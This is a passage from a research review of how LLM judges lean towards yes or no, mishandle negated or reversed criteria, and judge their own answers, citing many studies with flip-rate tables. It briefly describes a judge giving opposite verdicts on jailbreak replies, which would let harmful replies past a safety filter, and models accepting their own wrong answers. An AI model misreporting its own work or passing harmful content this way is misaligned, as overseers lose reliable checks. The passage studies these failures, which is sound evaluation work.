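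Reversal failure could produce some of these leans, as it did for the hypothetical judge that ignored the reversal, but it cannot fully explain those of Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B. These models answered yes to 42% and 38% of the "agree" questions. If they had ignored the word "disagree", they would have answered yes to the same shares of the reversed questions and leaned 8 and 12 points towards no. Instead, they answered yes to 78% and 92% of the reversed questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma answered yes to well over half of the "agree" questions, so reversal failure would push them towards yes, which is the direction observed. Complete failure would have lowered their accuracy on "disagree" questions to 26% and 28%. Their actual accuracy was 51% and 63%, so they did not fail completely, but they may have failed on some items.

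Gemma apparently accounted for the reversed wording in one task but not in the other. When asked whether it disagreed that a clause capped liability, it answered yes for 580 of the 623 uncapped clauses and only 102 of the 623 capped ones, which is mostly right. When asked whether it disagreed that a sentence defined a term, it answered yes for 522 of the 691 definitions and 231 of the 646 other sentences, which is mostly wrong.

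A single task can also account for most of a model's lean. Llama-3.3-70B answered yes to 98% of the "disagree" questions about definitions, whether or not the sentence was a definition. That task supplied 39% of the English texts but about 72% of the model's surplus yeses. Because every yes-or-no prompt listed "Yes" before "No", a preference for the first option would push all of these figures towards yes. Braun tried only one prompt for each wording. The counts are good evidence against a general lean towards no in English, but weaker evidence about how strongly any of these models leans towards yes.

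### Fourteen judges on four tasks

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested 14 models on work that companies commonly give to model judges. Each judge had to write one sentence of reasoning and then answer yes or no. There were four tasks, each with a positive and a reversed form:

- Truthfulness (1,000 answers to questions): is the answer truthful, or not truthful?
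- Jailbreaks (300 replies to harmful requests): did the reply provide concrete guidance towards the prohibited goal, or avoid it?
- Toxicity (1,000 texts): is the text toxic, or non-toxic?
- Grammar (1,000 sentences): is the sentence grammatically correct, or incorrect?

The table gives each judge's flip rate, averaged over the four tasks, and its lean.

| Judge | Flip rate | Lean (points) |
|---|---|---|
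| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.29% | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.69% | +2.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.97% | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.89% | +2.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47.72% | +0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.51% | −18.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.69% | −2.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.42% | −3.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8.23% | +1.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.00% | +2.19 |
| o4-mini | 7.57% | −0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 7.61% | −0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.69% | −0.83 |
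| GPT-5 | 5.77% | −1.38 |

In the last column, zero means no lean. The appendix by Hwang and colleagues defines each score as the share of yeses over both forms minus one half, which is the same as the lean used here. They also describe the scores as mean-centred, but this does not mean that zero is the average of the 14 judges. If it were, a judge with a plus sign might still lean towards no.

All four Llama models lean towards yes and all four OpenAI models lean towards no, while Qwen models go both ways. Hwang and colleagues see the consistency within Llama and OpenAI as a sign that the bias belongs to the model family, perhaps because of how the company trained it. But every model except Qwen 2.5 3B leans by less than 4 points. With 3,300 items, chance alone would move the figure for Llama 3.2 1B by about 0.7 points either way, so its lean of +0.19 is indistinguishable from zero.

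GPT-5-mini, the most consistent judge Hwang and colleagues tested, contradicted itself on 5.69% of items when they reversed the wording. When they gave it each prompt three times unchanged, its verdicts disagreed on only 0.8% of items, so random variation between runs can't explain most of the contradictions.

### Many contradictions and almost no lean

Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on about two-thirds of the items, yet it has the smallest lean in the table because its yes-yes and no-no pairs nearly cancel out. The lean is weighted by task size, and weighting the flip rate the same way brings it to 63%. Combined with the lean of +0.19, this implies that about 32% of the pairs were yes-yes and slightly under 32% were no-no. Qwen 2.5 3B contradicted itself about as often, but by the same calculation about 48% of its pairs were no-no and only 11% were yes-yes. Hwang and colleagues also saw,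 when they read its output, that it often answered no to both forms of a question.

A judge could show an even balance for several reasons. If it answered by coin toss, it would contradict itself on half the items, with no lean. Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on 92% of the grammar items, which is too many for guessing and means it nearly always gave the same answer to both forms of the question. A judge with reversal failure would do that too, and its lean would be zero if it accepted half of the items. A judge could also say yes too often on one task and no too often on another, so that the leans cancel in the total. Hwang and colleagues do not report each judge's lean on each task, so their figures cannot distinguish these cases.

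Qwen 2.5 14B had a flip rate of 4.3% on grammar but 70.9% on toxicity, where the 7B and 32B versions had rates of 5.7% and 8.3%. A plausible explanation is that it read "non-toxic" as "toxic". Judged only by its average lean of −3.53, the model would seem fairly unbiased.

After removing each model's overall lean, Hwang and colleagues found that the 14 judges tended towards yes on grammar and toxicity and towards no on jailbreaks and truthfulness. The judges also contradicted themselves more on jailbreaks and truthfulness (an average flip rate of about 25%) than on toxicity and grammar (about 17%).

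Some of the contradictions in the jailbreak task probably come from its wording, because a reply can contain some concrete guidance while avoiding much of it. In one case, the request was for a video game that glorified violence against civilians. When asked whether the reply gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 said yes because the reply outlined specific elements of the game. It also said yes when asked whether the reply avoided concrete guidance, because the description was only general. In another case, about stealing from a charity, GPT-5 said no to both questions, calling the reply too vague in one answer and pointing to a specific tactic in the other. In both cases, its written reasoning supported whichever verdict it gave. A company using this judge as a safety filter would block such a reply under one wording and let it through under the other.

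Three of these judges were also in Braun's experiment, where they leaned in the same directions but the two Llama models leaned much further. On "agree" and "disagree" in English, Braun measured leans towards yes of 13.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.0 for Llama-3.3-70B, about six times the 2.2 and 2.4 points measured here. GPT-4o was close to zero in both experiments, at −0.9 in Braun's and −0.6 here. The two experiments used different texts and different reversals, and only Hwang and colleagues asked for a reason before the answer, so it is unclear which of these differences caused the gap.

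### Social pressure or the statistics of language

*Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025) used models to test two explanations of why people tend to say yes. The social explanation is that people say yes to please the person asking or to avoid a confrontation. The distributional explanation is that "yes" is the more common answer in the language people hear, especially as children, and it becomes their default. Language models learn from text, so if the distributional explanation is right, they should pick up the same habit.

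Bhatt and Ivanova tested 16 open-weight models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. Each family had two pairs, each made up of a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. One set of 2,100 questions tested general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun or whether a trolley does. The other set had 2,056 questions about a short context. After the sentence "Chao is making Yan's job easier", for example, the question was whether Chao was helping Yan. In both sets, the right answer was yes for exactly half the questions. They compared the probabilities that each model assigned to "yes" and "no" and counted the more probable word as its answer.

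They then measured the bias as the share of yeses minus the share of noes, which is twice the surplus of yeses over one half. This differs slightly from the lean, because the general-knowledge set contains no reversed questions. A model that is merely too lenient about what counts as basking in the sun would score as a yes-sayer on that set. The second set is closer to a real reversal, since it includes questions about both whether Chao is helping Yan and whether Chao is hindering Yan.

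Whether a model favoured yes or no depended on its family, the questions and the prompt. With no instructions or examples, all four families favoured yes on general knowledge, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo favoured no on the questions with a context. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reversed some of these biases. MPT changed from yes to no on general knowledge, and Falcon did the same on the questions with a context. Models in the same family favoured the same answer when the questions and prompt were the same.

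Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that yes-saying in people is probably social, because models trained on human language do not reproduce it. The result counts against a simple version of the distributional explanation, but it is weaker evidence about people. A model's training text differs greatly from the speech a child hears. It also contains agreement produced by social pressure, so the social and distributional explanations do not make clearly different predictions about models. The experiment also provides no evidence about low effort, the explanation that Hu and colleagues tested on Italian speakers.

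Training to follow instructions reduced the bias on average. On general knowledge, it reduced the lean by about 8 points when the prompt contained only the question and 7 when it included examples. On the other set, the reductions were 2 and 8 points. This fits poorly with the idea that such training teaches models to agree with whatever the user asks, at least for these older models and simple questions.

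### Two corrections

Bhatt and Ivanova also tried to remove the bias by adjusting the probabilities before choosing an answer. Their "Generic" correction measures how strongly the model prefers "yes" or "no" when there is no question, and subtracts that preference from its answer to each question. Their "Specific" correction uses 80% of the questions to find the average gap between the log-probabilities of the two words, and adjusts the other 20% to cancel it. If "yes" is ahead by 0.8 on average, the correction lowers "yes" and raises "no" by 0.4 each. Repeating this five times with different splits gives every question a corrected answer.

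The Specific correction reduced the average bias by 91% to 106%, where 100% would remove it exactly. It also raised average accuracy by 1% to 7% of its original value. The Generic correction removed 56% of the bias in one condition and overshot in the other three, once producing a bias about as large in the opposite direction. It lowered accuracy in three of the four conditions, by up to 13%. A model's preference when it is given no question evidently does not predict its preference when judging something well, which is consistent with the biases switching between question sets.

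The better correction assumes that an unbiased judge would favour "yes" and "no" equally on average, which was reasonable because half of the right answers were yes. But if a judge checks a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, a good judge should favour yes. The correction would treat that preference as bias and push the judge towards rejecting right answers. The tester therefore needs a sample of the same kind as the material to be judged, with known answers, half of them yes. The method also needs the probabilities of individual words, which some companies do not offer for their models.

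### Newer models

The biases persist in experiments published in 2026, which include much more recent models. Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models short reasoning problems about probability. In a typical problem, they told the model that one person must be at the party and asked whether it is true that this person will probably be there. Only some of the suggested conclusions follow, and each appears in both a positive and a negated question. The negated questions replace a word with its opposite, such as "true" with "false", except in a few forms such as "Does it not follow that...?" Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that allowed it.

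Their measure of bias is the accuracy on questions where yes is right minus the accuracy on questions where no is right. Halving it gives the lean, as long as the model always answers yes or no. Among the best-known models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned 5 points towards yes, Claude Opus 4.7 leaned 12 points towards no, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini leaned 17 points towards no. OpenAI's two open-weight models in the panel also leaned towards no, by 12 and 16 points, so the direction that Hwang and colleagues found for that company held up here. The Qwen 3 series, on the other hand, had no common direction:

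| Qwen 3 model (billions of parameters) | Lean (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | +42.1 |
| 1.7 | +26.5 |
| 4 | −28.4 |
| 8 | +13.8 |
| 14 | −19.7 |
| 32 | −8.7 |

The 4-billion model had to answer in a fixed yes-or-no format because it otherwise often gave neither answer, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the others. Even without that model, the direction of the lean changes with size. The Llama models also differed, with Llama 3.1 8B leaning 1 point towards yes and Llama 3.2 3B about 25 points towards no.

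The problems were hard for these models, which may explain why the leans are so much larger than those in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% both on questions where yes was right and on questions where no was right. The largest biases in Huang's moral dilemmas also appeared where models were close to undecided. Opus 4.7's lean came entirely from negated questions. On positive questions, its accuracy was 89% when the conclusion followed and 87% when it did not. On negated questions, it said yes about a quarter of the time in both cases, so its answers barely depended on whether the conclusion followed.

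GPT-5.4-mini's lean varied with the type of question, so a lean should not be treated as a fixed trait. With reasoning turned off, its two answers to Huang's dilemmas almost mirrored each other, and it leaned only about half a point towards yes, compared with 17 points towards no on the probability problems. On the dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning leaned 37 points towards no, far more than any OpenAI model in the experiments described here.

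However, moral questions do not always produce large leans. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked models whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, with the answer options in both orders, and the largest lean was 3.3 points. But when a user pressed the model about its answer, the lean shifted significantly towards no in 37 of the 90 combinations of model and pressuring line, and towards yes in nine. The largest shift was 13 points towards no, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a model already gives the same answer to one of the two wordings every time, averaging the wordings removes only part of such a shift.

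Letting models reason before they answer reduces the lean of some of them. In Huang's experiment, reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's lean about 35 points closer to zero, and the leans of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 about 15 points closer. GPT-5.4-mini's lean rose from 0.5 points without reasoning to 9.5 with some, and was still 5.5 at the highest setting tested. Models also do not always reason when a setting requests it. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 96.5% of the questions without any reasoning text.

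## Negated questions and negated criteria

A judge can get a reversed question wrong because it favours one answer word, or because it mishandles the reversal itself. Some wordings cause far more mishandled reversals than others. People reverse questions for model judges in four main ways, shown here for a chatbot's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia:

- Adding "not": Is it not correct that Sydney is the capital?
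- Using an antonym: Is it incorrect that Sydney is the capital?
- Asking for the wrong items: Which of these answers are incorrect: Sydney, Canberra, Perth?
- Describing a fault to penalise: The reply names the wrong city (minus 5 points).

When a question contains "not" or an antonym, the judge has to work out, for example, whether Sydney is the capital and then swap yes and no. When the prompt asks for the wrong items, the judge has to find the right city and list all the others. When a criterion describes a fault, the judge says yes if the reply contains the fault, and the scoring program does the inverting by subtracting points. However, the judge may instead consider whether the reply is good, and say yes when the fault is absent.

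### "Not correct" and "incorrect"

A yes to "Is it not correct that Sydney is the capital?" is ambiguous, because people also use such questions to invite agreement. Asking "Is it incorrect that Sydney is the capital?" avoids this, because a yes can only mean that Sydney is not the capital.

Hasan and colleagues measured the difference by asking each of their 29 models 2,400 matched pairs of questions about probability. One question in each pair used "incorrect" or "invalid", and the other used "not correct" or "not valid". Average accuracy was 52.3% with the antonyms and 33.6% with "not". The gap was much larger for some of the strongest models:

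| Model | Accuracy with "incorrect" or "invalid" | Accuracy with "not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 66.6% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 59.1% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so an accuracy of 17.5% means that Sonnet 4.6 usually gave the answer that would have been right for "Is it correct that...?" We would expect this from a model that took the question as an invitation to agree. If so, the model understood a common English usage and the tester chose a bad wording. But invited agreement may not be the whole explanation. "Is it not probable that...?" can also invite agreement, yet the models answered it correctly 56.5% of the time, about as often as the questions with antonyms. "Does it not follow that...?" brought accuracy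 down to 29.2%.

Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, attached "not" to the answer instead of the verb, asking whether "not Beijing", meaning some other city, is the capital of China. This avoided the ambiguity of "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?", where a yes could mean that Beijing is the capital or that it isn't.

Antonyms are safer than "not", but they still make questions harder. In Hasan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell from 71.0% with "Is it true that...?" to 58.4% with "Is it false that...?", and from 67.6% with "valid" to 48.8% with "invalid". An antonym may also not be an exact opposite, as with "avoid" for "provide" in Hwang and colleagues' jailbreak questions.

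### Asking for the wrong answers

Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, gave models a problem with four or five candidate answers and asked for "the correct ones" in one prompt and "the incorrect ones" in another. A consistent model would label as correct exactly the answers that it didn't label as incorrect.

The measure of inconsistency uses F1, which is twice the number of items that two sets share, divided by the sum of their sizes:

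inconsistency = 1 − F1(answers listed as correct, answers not listed as incorrect)

One problem was to find the largest whole number n for which 101n² is at most 10,000, with options from 7 to 11. GPT-4 correctly chose 9. When asked for the incorrect options, it listed 9, 10 and 11, which implied that 7 and 8 were correct. The sets {9} and {7, 8} do not overlap, so F1 is zero and the inconsistency is 100%. If GPT-4 had listed 7, 8 and 10 and omitted only 11, the implied set would have been {9, 11}, with an F1 of 2/3 and an inconsistency of 33%. The measure therefore counts an incomplete list as a partial contradiction, and its values are not comparable with flip rates.

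Averaged over three sets of mathematics and science problems, the inconsistency ranged from 40% for GPT-4 to 80% for Llama 3 8B. Qwen 2.5 72B, Mixtral, Llama 3.3 70B and Falcon 40B scored between 60% and 75%. All six models are several generations old, so these figures are not a reliable guide to how current models behave. Random variation does not explain the inconsistency, because the scores barely changed when Ahn and Yin repeated the prompts five times. Replacing "correct" with "right" or "appropriate" also made little difference in most cases.

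Some of the inconsistency came from unusable output. The open models often ignored the required answer format or stopped early, so Ahn and Yin couldn't extract an answer. A model that returns nothing to both prompts scores 100% on inconsistency, because it lists no answers as correct in one and, by listing none as incorrect in the other, implies that all of them are correct. GPT-4 followed the format more reliably, which probably accounts for part of its lead.

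To test whether negation caused the inconsistency, Ahn and Yin compared the models' inconsistency scores with their error rates on CondaQA, a set of reading questions about negated sentences. The correlation was 0.67, which they take as confirmation. But with only six models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Weak models also tend to do badly on both tests, whatever causes the inconsistency.

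Two changes to the prompts provide more direct evidence. Both made GPT-4 more consistent on one of the problem sets:

- Ahn and Yin showed the model the reasoning behind each candidate answer.
- They added a sentence to the reversed prompt explaining that the incorrect options are simply those that differ from the correct ones.

The added sentence contains no information about the mathematics, so its benefit suggests that the word "incorrect" was part of the problem. Showing the reasoning could instead help by making it easier to tell which answers are right.

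Ahn and Yin also used the two prompts together, selecting an answer only if both supported it. Compared with self-consistency, which means solving the problem several times and taking the most common answer, this raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell slightly on two problem sets and rose slightly on the third. Llama 3 did reasonably well when asked for the correct answers but far worse when asked for the incorrect ones, so the reversed prompt added little useful information.

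### One rule in four clause structures

The best current evidence comes from Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, who tested criteria for conversations between a counsellor and a client. They wrote each of 12 criteria in four ways, in both Korean and English. In shortened form, the versions of one criterion are:

- Affirmative: The counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn.
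- Negated: The counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising the conversation.
- Conditional: If the client has not declined a summary, the counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn.
- Exception: The counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn. This does not apply if the client has declined a summary.

The affirmative and negated versions mean the same because "not" and "without" cancel out, and the conditional and exception versions are also equivalent to each other. A judge should therefore give the same verdict to both members of a pair, whereas it should give opposite answers to a question and its reversal. This helps separate the two causes of error. A judge that always gives the verdict "met" never contradicts itself, so a contradiction must come from something else, such as a misread clause, random variation or a reaction to negative words.

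Han and Kim tested six low-cost models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. They used 60 real support conversations, translated into Korean, and 144 short constructed ones. Including those sent to Claude Opus 5.5 as a reference model, they made 51,744 requests. The judge could answer "met", "violated" or "not applicable", and in most requests it had to write one sentence of reasoning first.

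The odds that two judges disagreed were 5.6 times as high for the negated, conditional and exception versions as for the affirmative ones. Some of this increase has causes other than negation. In the conditional and exception versions, "not applicable" can be a correct verdict, so judges have one more verdict to disagree about. In some conversations, the client also hinted at the exception without stating it, and the models differed widely in how literally they applied the rule.

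Comparing only the affirmative and negated versions shows the effect of negation more clearly. On the constructed conversations, Han and Kim measured agreement between models from different companies on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With Korean criteria, agreement fell from 0.83 for affirmative versions to 0.51 for negated ones. With English criteria, it fell less, from 0.89 to 0.78.

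The next table shows how often each judge contradicted itself on a pair of versions with the same meaning, again on the constructed conversations.

| Judge | Flip rate, Korean criteria | Flip rate, English criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 10.1% |
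| GPT-5.4 nano | 24.3% | 9.7% |

At least one verdict in every contradictory pair must be wrong, so these rates reveal errors without human labels. They miss cases where a judge is wrong about both versions. They also include some random variation, especially for GPT-5.4 nano, which was the least consistent when Han and Kim repeated identical requests.

Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted itself on 3.5% of the affirmative and negated pairs in Korean and on none in English. This could be because the model is larger or because it reasoned before answering, a feature Han and Kim could not turn off. It also returned no verdict in 9.5% of cases, mostly because it ran out of space, and those cases may have been harder than average.

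In one case, a counsellor ended a conversation with a summary, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether this satisfied a rule about summaries. The rule was worded both affirmatively and negatively, in English and Korean. The model answered "met" for every version except the negated Korean one. It judged that one "violated", giving as its reason that the counsellor did summarise the conversation in the final turn. The model had read the conversation correctly but inverted the rule, so someone who checked only the written reason would have missed the error.

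The same criterion produced 25 cases in which a model contradicted itself in Korean but not in English. In 23 of them, the verdict on the Korean negated version was the one that disagreed with the others. The drop in agreement on Korean negated items came mainly from five of the 12 criteria, while the other seven showed smaller differences between the languages, in both directions. This suggests a problem with particular sentences rather than with Korean negation in general. Claude drafted all the criteria and no person reviewed them before the experiment, so some of the Korean sentences may be awkward enough to confuse people too.

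Asking for a sentence of reasoning raised agreement between models from different companies from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean criteria and from 0.71 to 0.78 with English ones. Han and Kim recommend stating requirements affirmatively where possible, and the results support this in both languages.

### Reversing a criterion

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran the opposite test, in which the meaning changes and the verdict should too. They used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with grading criteria written by clinicians. For each one, the judge assessed a response against a criterion and then against a reversed version of it. The judge changed its verdict for only 16.8% of the responses written by Google's Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Meta's Llama.

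These figures look far worse than Han and Kim's, but they come from a much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, although Bagaria and colleagues inspected them. In their counts, most of the unchanged verdicts were of one kind. The leans in the last row come from applying the usual formula to these counts, with "satisfied" treated as yes.

| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
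|---|---|---|
| One satisfied, one violated | 168 | 322 |
| Both violated | 824 | 646 |
| Both satisfied | 8 | 31 |
| Lean (points) | −40.8 | −30.8 |

A judge that ignored the reversals would have repeated its acceptances as well as its rejections. This judge repeated at most 16% of its acceptances for Gemma's responses and at most 31% for Llama's, so ignoring the reversals cannot be the main explanation. The pattern looks more like a tendency to answer "no" regardless of the question.

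Another experiment by Bagaria and colleagues is evidence against the judge having a general habit of saying no. They kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one response that satisfied it and one that violated it. The same judge accepted both responses in 107 of the 493 pairs and rejected both in 112, so it had almost no bias toward either verdict. It judged both responses correctly in only 37.7% of the pairs and both incorrectly in 17.8%. A judge this inaccurate with ordinary criteria would fail on many reversed ones even if it had no trouble with negation.

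Many of the double rejections may also have been correct. Suppose a criterion requires the response to recommend a certain drug, and the reversed version requires it to advise against the drug. A response that never mentions the drug fails both. Bagaria and colleagues checked manually that the reversed criteria had the intended opposite meaning, but opposites of this kind can both be false. If the set contains many such pairs, the figures of 16.8% and 32.2% overstate the judge's errors.

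The judge also returned "violated" more often for criteria containing words such as "not" and "fail". Negative words could be biasing the judge, which would also produce contradictions in Han and Kim's test. But if some of those criteria describe faults, a good response should not meet them, and "violated" was the correct verdict.

### Criteria that subtract points

A rubric can avoid negation by describing faults. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions with 12,337 criteria written by legal experts, each worth between −10 and +10 points. One question concerns a man who kept a flying disc that a courier had delivered to him by mistake. An answer earns 7 points for stating that this was not fraud, and loses 5 for calling his refusal to return the disc fraud. On another question, about a disputed loan, an answer loses 6 points for advising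 the defendant to admit to the loan as a tactic.

The judge decides only whether the answer meets each description, and the program adds up the points. For a penalty, "met" lowers the score. A judge that takes "met" to mean "the answer does well on this point" will mark every penalty the wrong way round. An answer that correctly says there was no fraud will lose 5 points, and an answer that says there was fraud will lose none.

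Chen and colleagues warn the judge in its instructions that some criteria describe negative behaviour and carry negative points, and tell it to decide whether the description applies, not whether the answer is good. In their example, an employee asks what to do after an unfair dismissal and receives sound advice. The criterion is that the answer gives clearly wrong or misleading legal information, so the judge should output "false" and explain that the answer did not trigger the criterion.

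The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with legal experts on 79.36% of the individual criteria in a sample of answers to 50 questions. Chen and colleagues do not report agreement on penalties separately or test the judge without the special instructions, so this result does not show how often the judge gets penalties backwards or how much the instructions help.

A negated requirement and a penalty can express similar rules with different numbers of negatives. The requirement "The answer does not give legal information without telling the reader to check it" has two, which the judge must cancel. The penalty "The answer gives legal information and does not tell the reader to check it" has one. "The answer identifies the refusal as fraud" has none, and the only thing the judge can get backwards is the meaning of "met".

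### Failure to process negation, or habit

Language models can fail to act on a negation even when a question asks for a name instead of a yes or no, so yes-saying cannot explain these errors. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and, separately, "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer ("Madrid", for example) to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

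Kim and colleagues had used a similar test on older models. They called it "negation blindness" when a model answered the positive question correctly and gave the same answer to the negated one. This definition excludes errors caused by not knowing the answer, but they divided the number of such cases by the total number of questions, so a model that knows few answers can score well. Yoon and colleagues divided by the number of questions the model had answered correctly, which makes models easier to compare.

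Yoon and colleagues also looked inside four open-weight models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They found that "not" weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer and strengthens another answer of the same type, such as "Paris". When they removed the internal signal that "not" produces, the original answer came back in up to 48.6% of cases. Suppression fails when the model's support for the original answer is too strong, which explains why the models repeated that answer more often when they were confident.

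These rates probably overstate the problem for judges. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and a model could reasonably treat it as a typo. It also requires the model to find a different answer, while a judge only has to choose the other verdict. Han and Kim's much lower flip rates in English, from 2.8% to 10.1%, come from a task closer to judging.

A model that habitually gives the same answer can look blind to negation when it has only two answers to choose from. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed that someone in a moral dilemma "should" do something, and whether they agreed that the person "should not". Four small open-weight models agreed with 24% of the "should" statements and 23% of the "should not" statements, a lean of about 27 points towards no. Models from US companies leaned about 4 points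 towards no, and models from Chinese companies about 8 points towards yes. Elkins and Chun describe the small models as blind to negation because they agreed equally rarely with both kinds of statement.

The results for single dilemmas fit no-saying better than ignoring the word "not". In one, a repairman could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The small models agreed 52% of the time that he should. If they had ignored "not", they would also have agreed about 52% of the time that he should not, but they never did. They were consistent in a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, always agreeing that he should fire and never that he should not.

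Human reviewers found that 13% of a sample of the responses, and 32% of those from small models, gave reasons that contradicted the stated decision. For example, a model might disagree that the man should not rob the store, then explain why robbery is wrong. It may have ignored "not" or reacted to the robbery instead of the statement. But the models had to give their decision before their reasons, so the decision could also have come from habit and the reasons from the model's actual view.

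Hasan and colleagues found both causes, in different models. Their smallest Qwen 3 model said yes to nearly everything, even when the question contained no negation. It was right on 99.7% of positive questions when the answer was yes, and on 3.0% when it was no. Gemma 4 31B was right on about 98% of positive questions whichever answer was correct, so it had no visible habit of favoring one answer. Its errors appeared when the question was negated, and were much more frequent with "not correct" than with "incorrect". Across all 29 models, performance on the weaker of the two answers was much the same with or without negated questions, with a correlation of 0.90. This suggests that negation was not the main source of the bias for most of these models.

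A judge's confidence may help separate the causes of its contradictions. Yoon and colleagues found more negation failures when models were confident in the original answer, while Huang found that contradictions on moral dilemmas mostly occurred when models were nearly undecided. If both patterns hold for judges, contradictions about easy answers suggest mishandled negation, and contradictions about borderline ones suggest habit. No experiment has tested this on one judge with one set of answers.

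Current evidence suggests that habit is the larger problem in small models, while the wording of the negation matters more in stronger ones. Many of the stronger models' errors come from ambiguous questions and double negatives that the prompt's author could have avoided. With clearly worded English criteria, mishandled negation probably affects at most a few percent of the best current judges' verdicts. That estimate rests mainly on Han and Kim's 12 criteria and may be too low for longer rules or other languages.

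## When the model judges its own answer

Developers often have a model check its own work. A coding assistant may review a patch it has just written, and a chatbot may withhold an answer it rates as doubtful. A model may accept its own wrong answer because of yes-saying or leniency, just as it may accept any other wrong answer. It may also accept the answer because it has already given it, which is called commitment. Commitment differs from self-preference, which can lead a model to favour its own text even when nothing in the prompt links the text to the model.

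### Forms of self-evaluation

Testers obtain self-evaluations in four main ways:

| Form | What the model does | What counts as acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no check | Replies to "Is your answer correct?" | "Yes" or "correct" |
| Probability of truth | Chooses between "True" and "False", while the tester reads off the probabilities | A high probability of "True" |
| Score | Rates the answer, for example from 0 to 10 | A high number for correctness, a low one for risk |
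| Fresh solution | Solves the problem again | A new answer that matches the old one |

Yes-or-no checks normally use the positive form. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), for example, uses the prompt "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" The exact wording can matter even when yes always means acceptance. *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested five wordings on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images as well as text. A yes kept the answer and a no made the model try again. Final accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 52.4% across the wordings on general questions about images, but only from 81.6% to 82.2% on science questions. Because none of the wordings was reversed, we can't tell whether the better ones helped the model spot errors or only changed how often it said no.

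Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the probability method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They sampled a model's answer to a question, showed it back to the model, and offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". They used the probability of the first option, called P(True), as the model's confidence in its answer. They suspected that a model's own samples are harder for it to judge than options written by people, because the samples may lie close to the model's own boundary between valid and invalid answers.

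Some of the probability can go to words other than "True" and "False". One version in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) corrects for this:

normalised P(True) = P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)]

If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, dividing 0.6 by the total of 0.8 gives 0.75. This division does not remove a preference for the word "True" itself. Removing that would require a reversed question.

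Researchers often grade such confidence values by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A bias that raises every value equally does not affect AUROC, because the order stays the same. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) used AUROC to compare two P(True) prompts on five small models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.55 with the default prompt and 0.62 with one that described the task as an audit. TinyLlama scored 0.36 with the default prompt, which means it usually gave higher values to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.89 on difficult science questions. "True" meant acceptance in both prompts, so these differences are not evidence for or against yes-saying.

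A model can also state its confidence in the same reply as its answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares this stated confidence with two other measures: a later P(True) check, and the share of three additional answers that match the original. The matching measure doesn't ask the model for a verdict, so a preference for "yes" or "True" cannot affect it directly.

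### The same patch in a different turn

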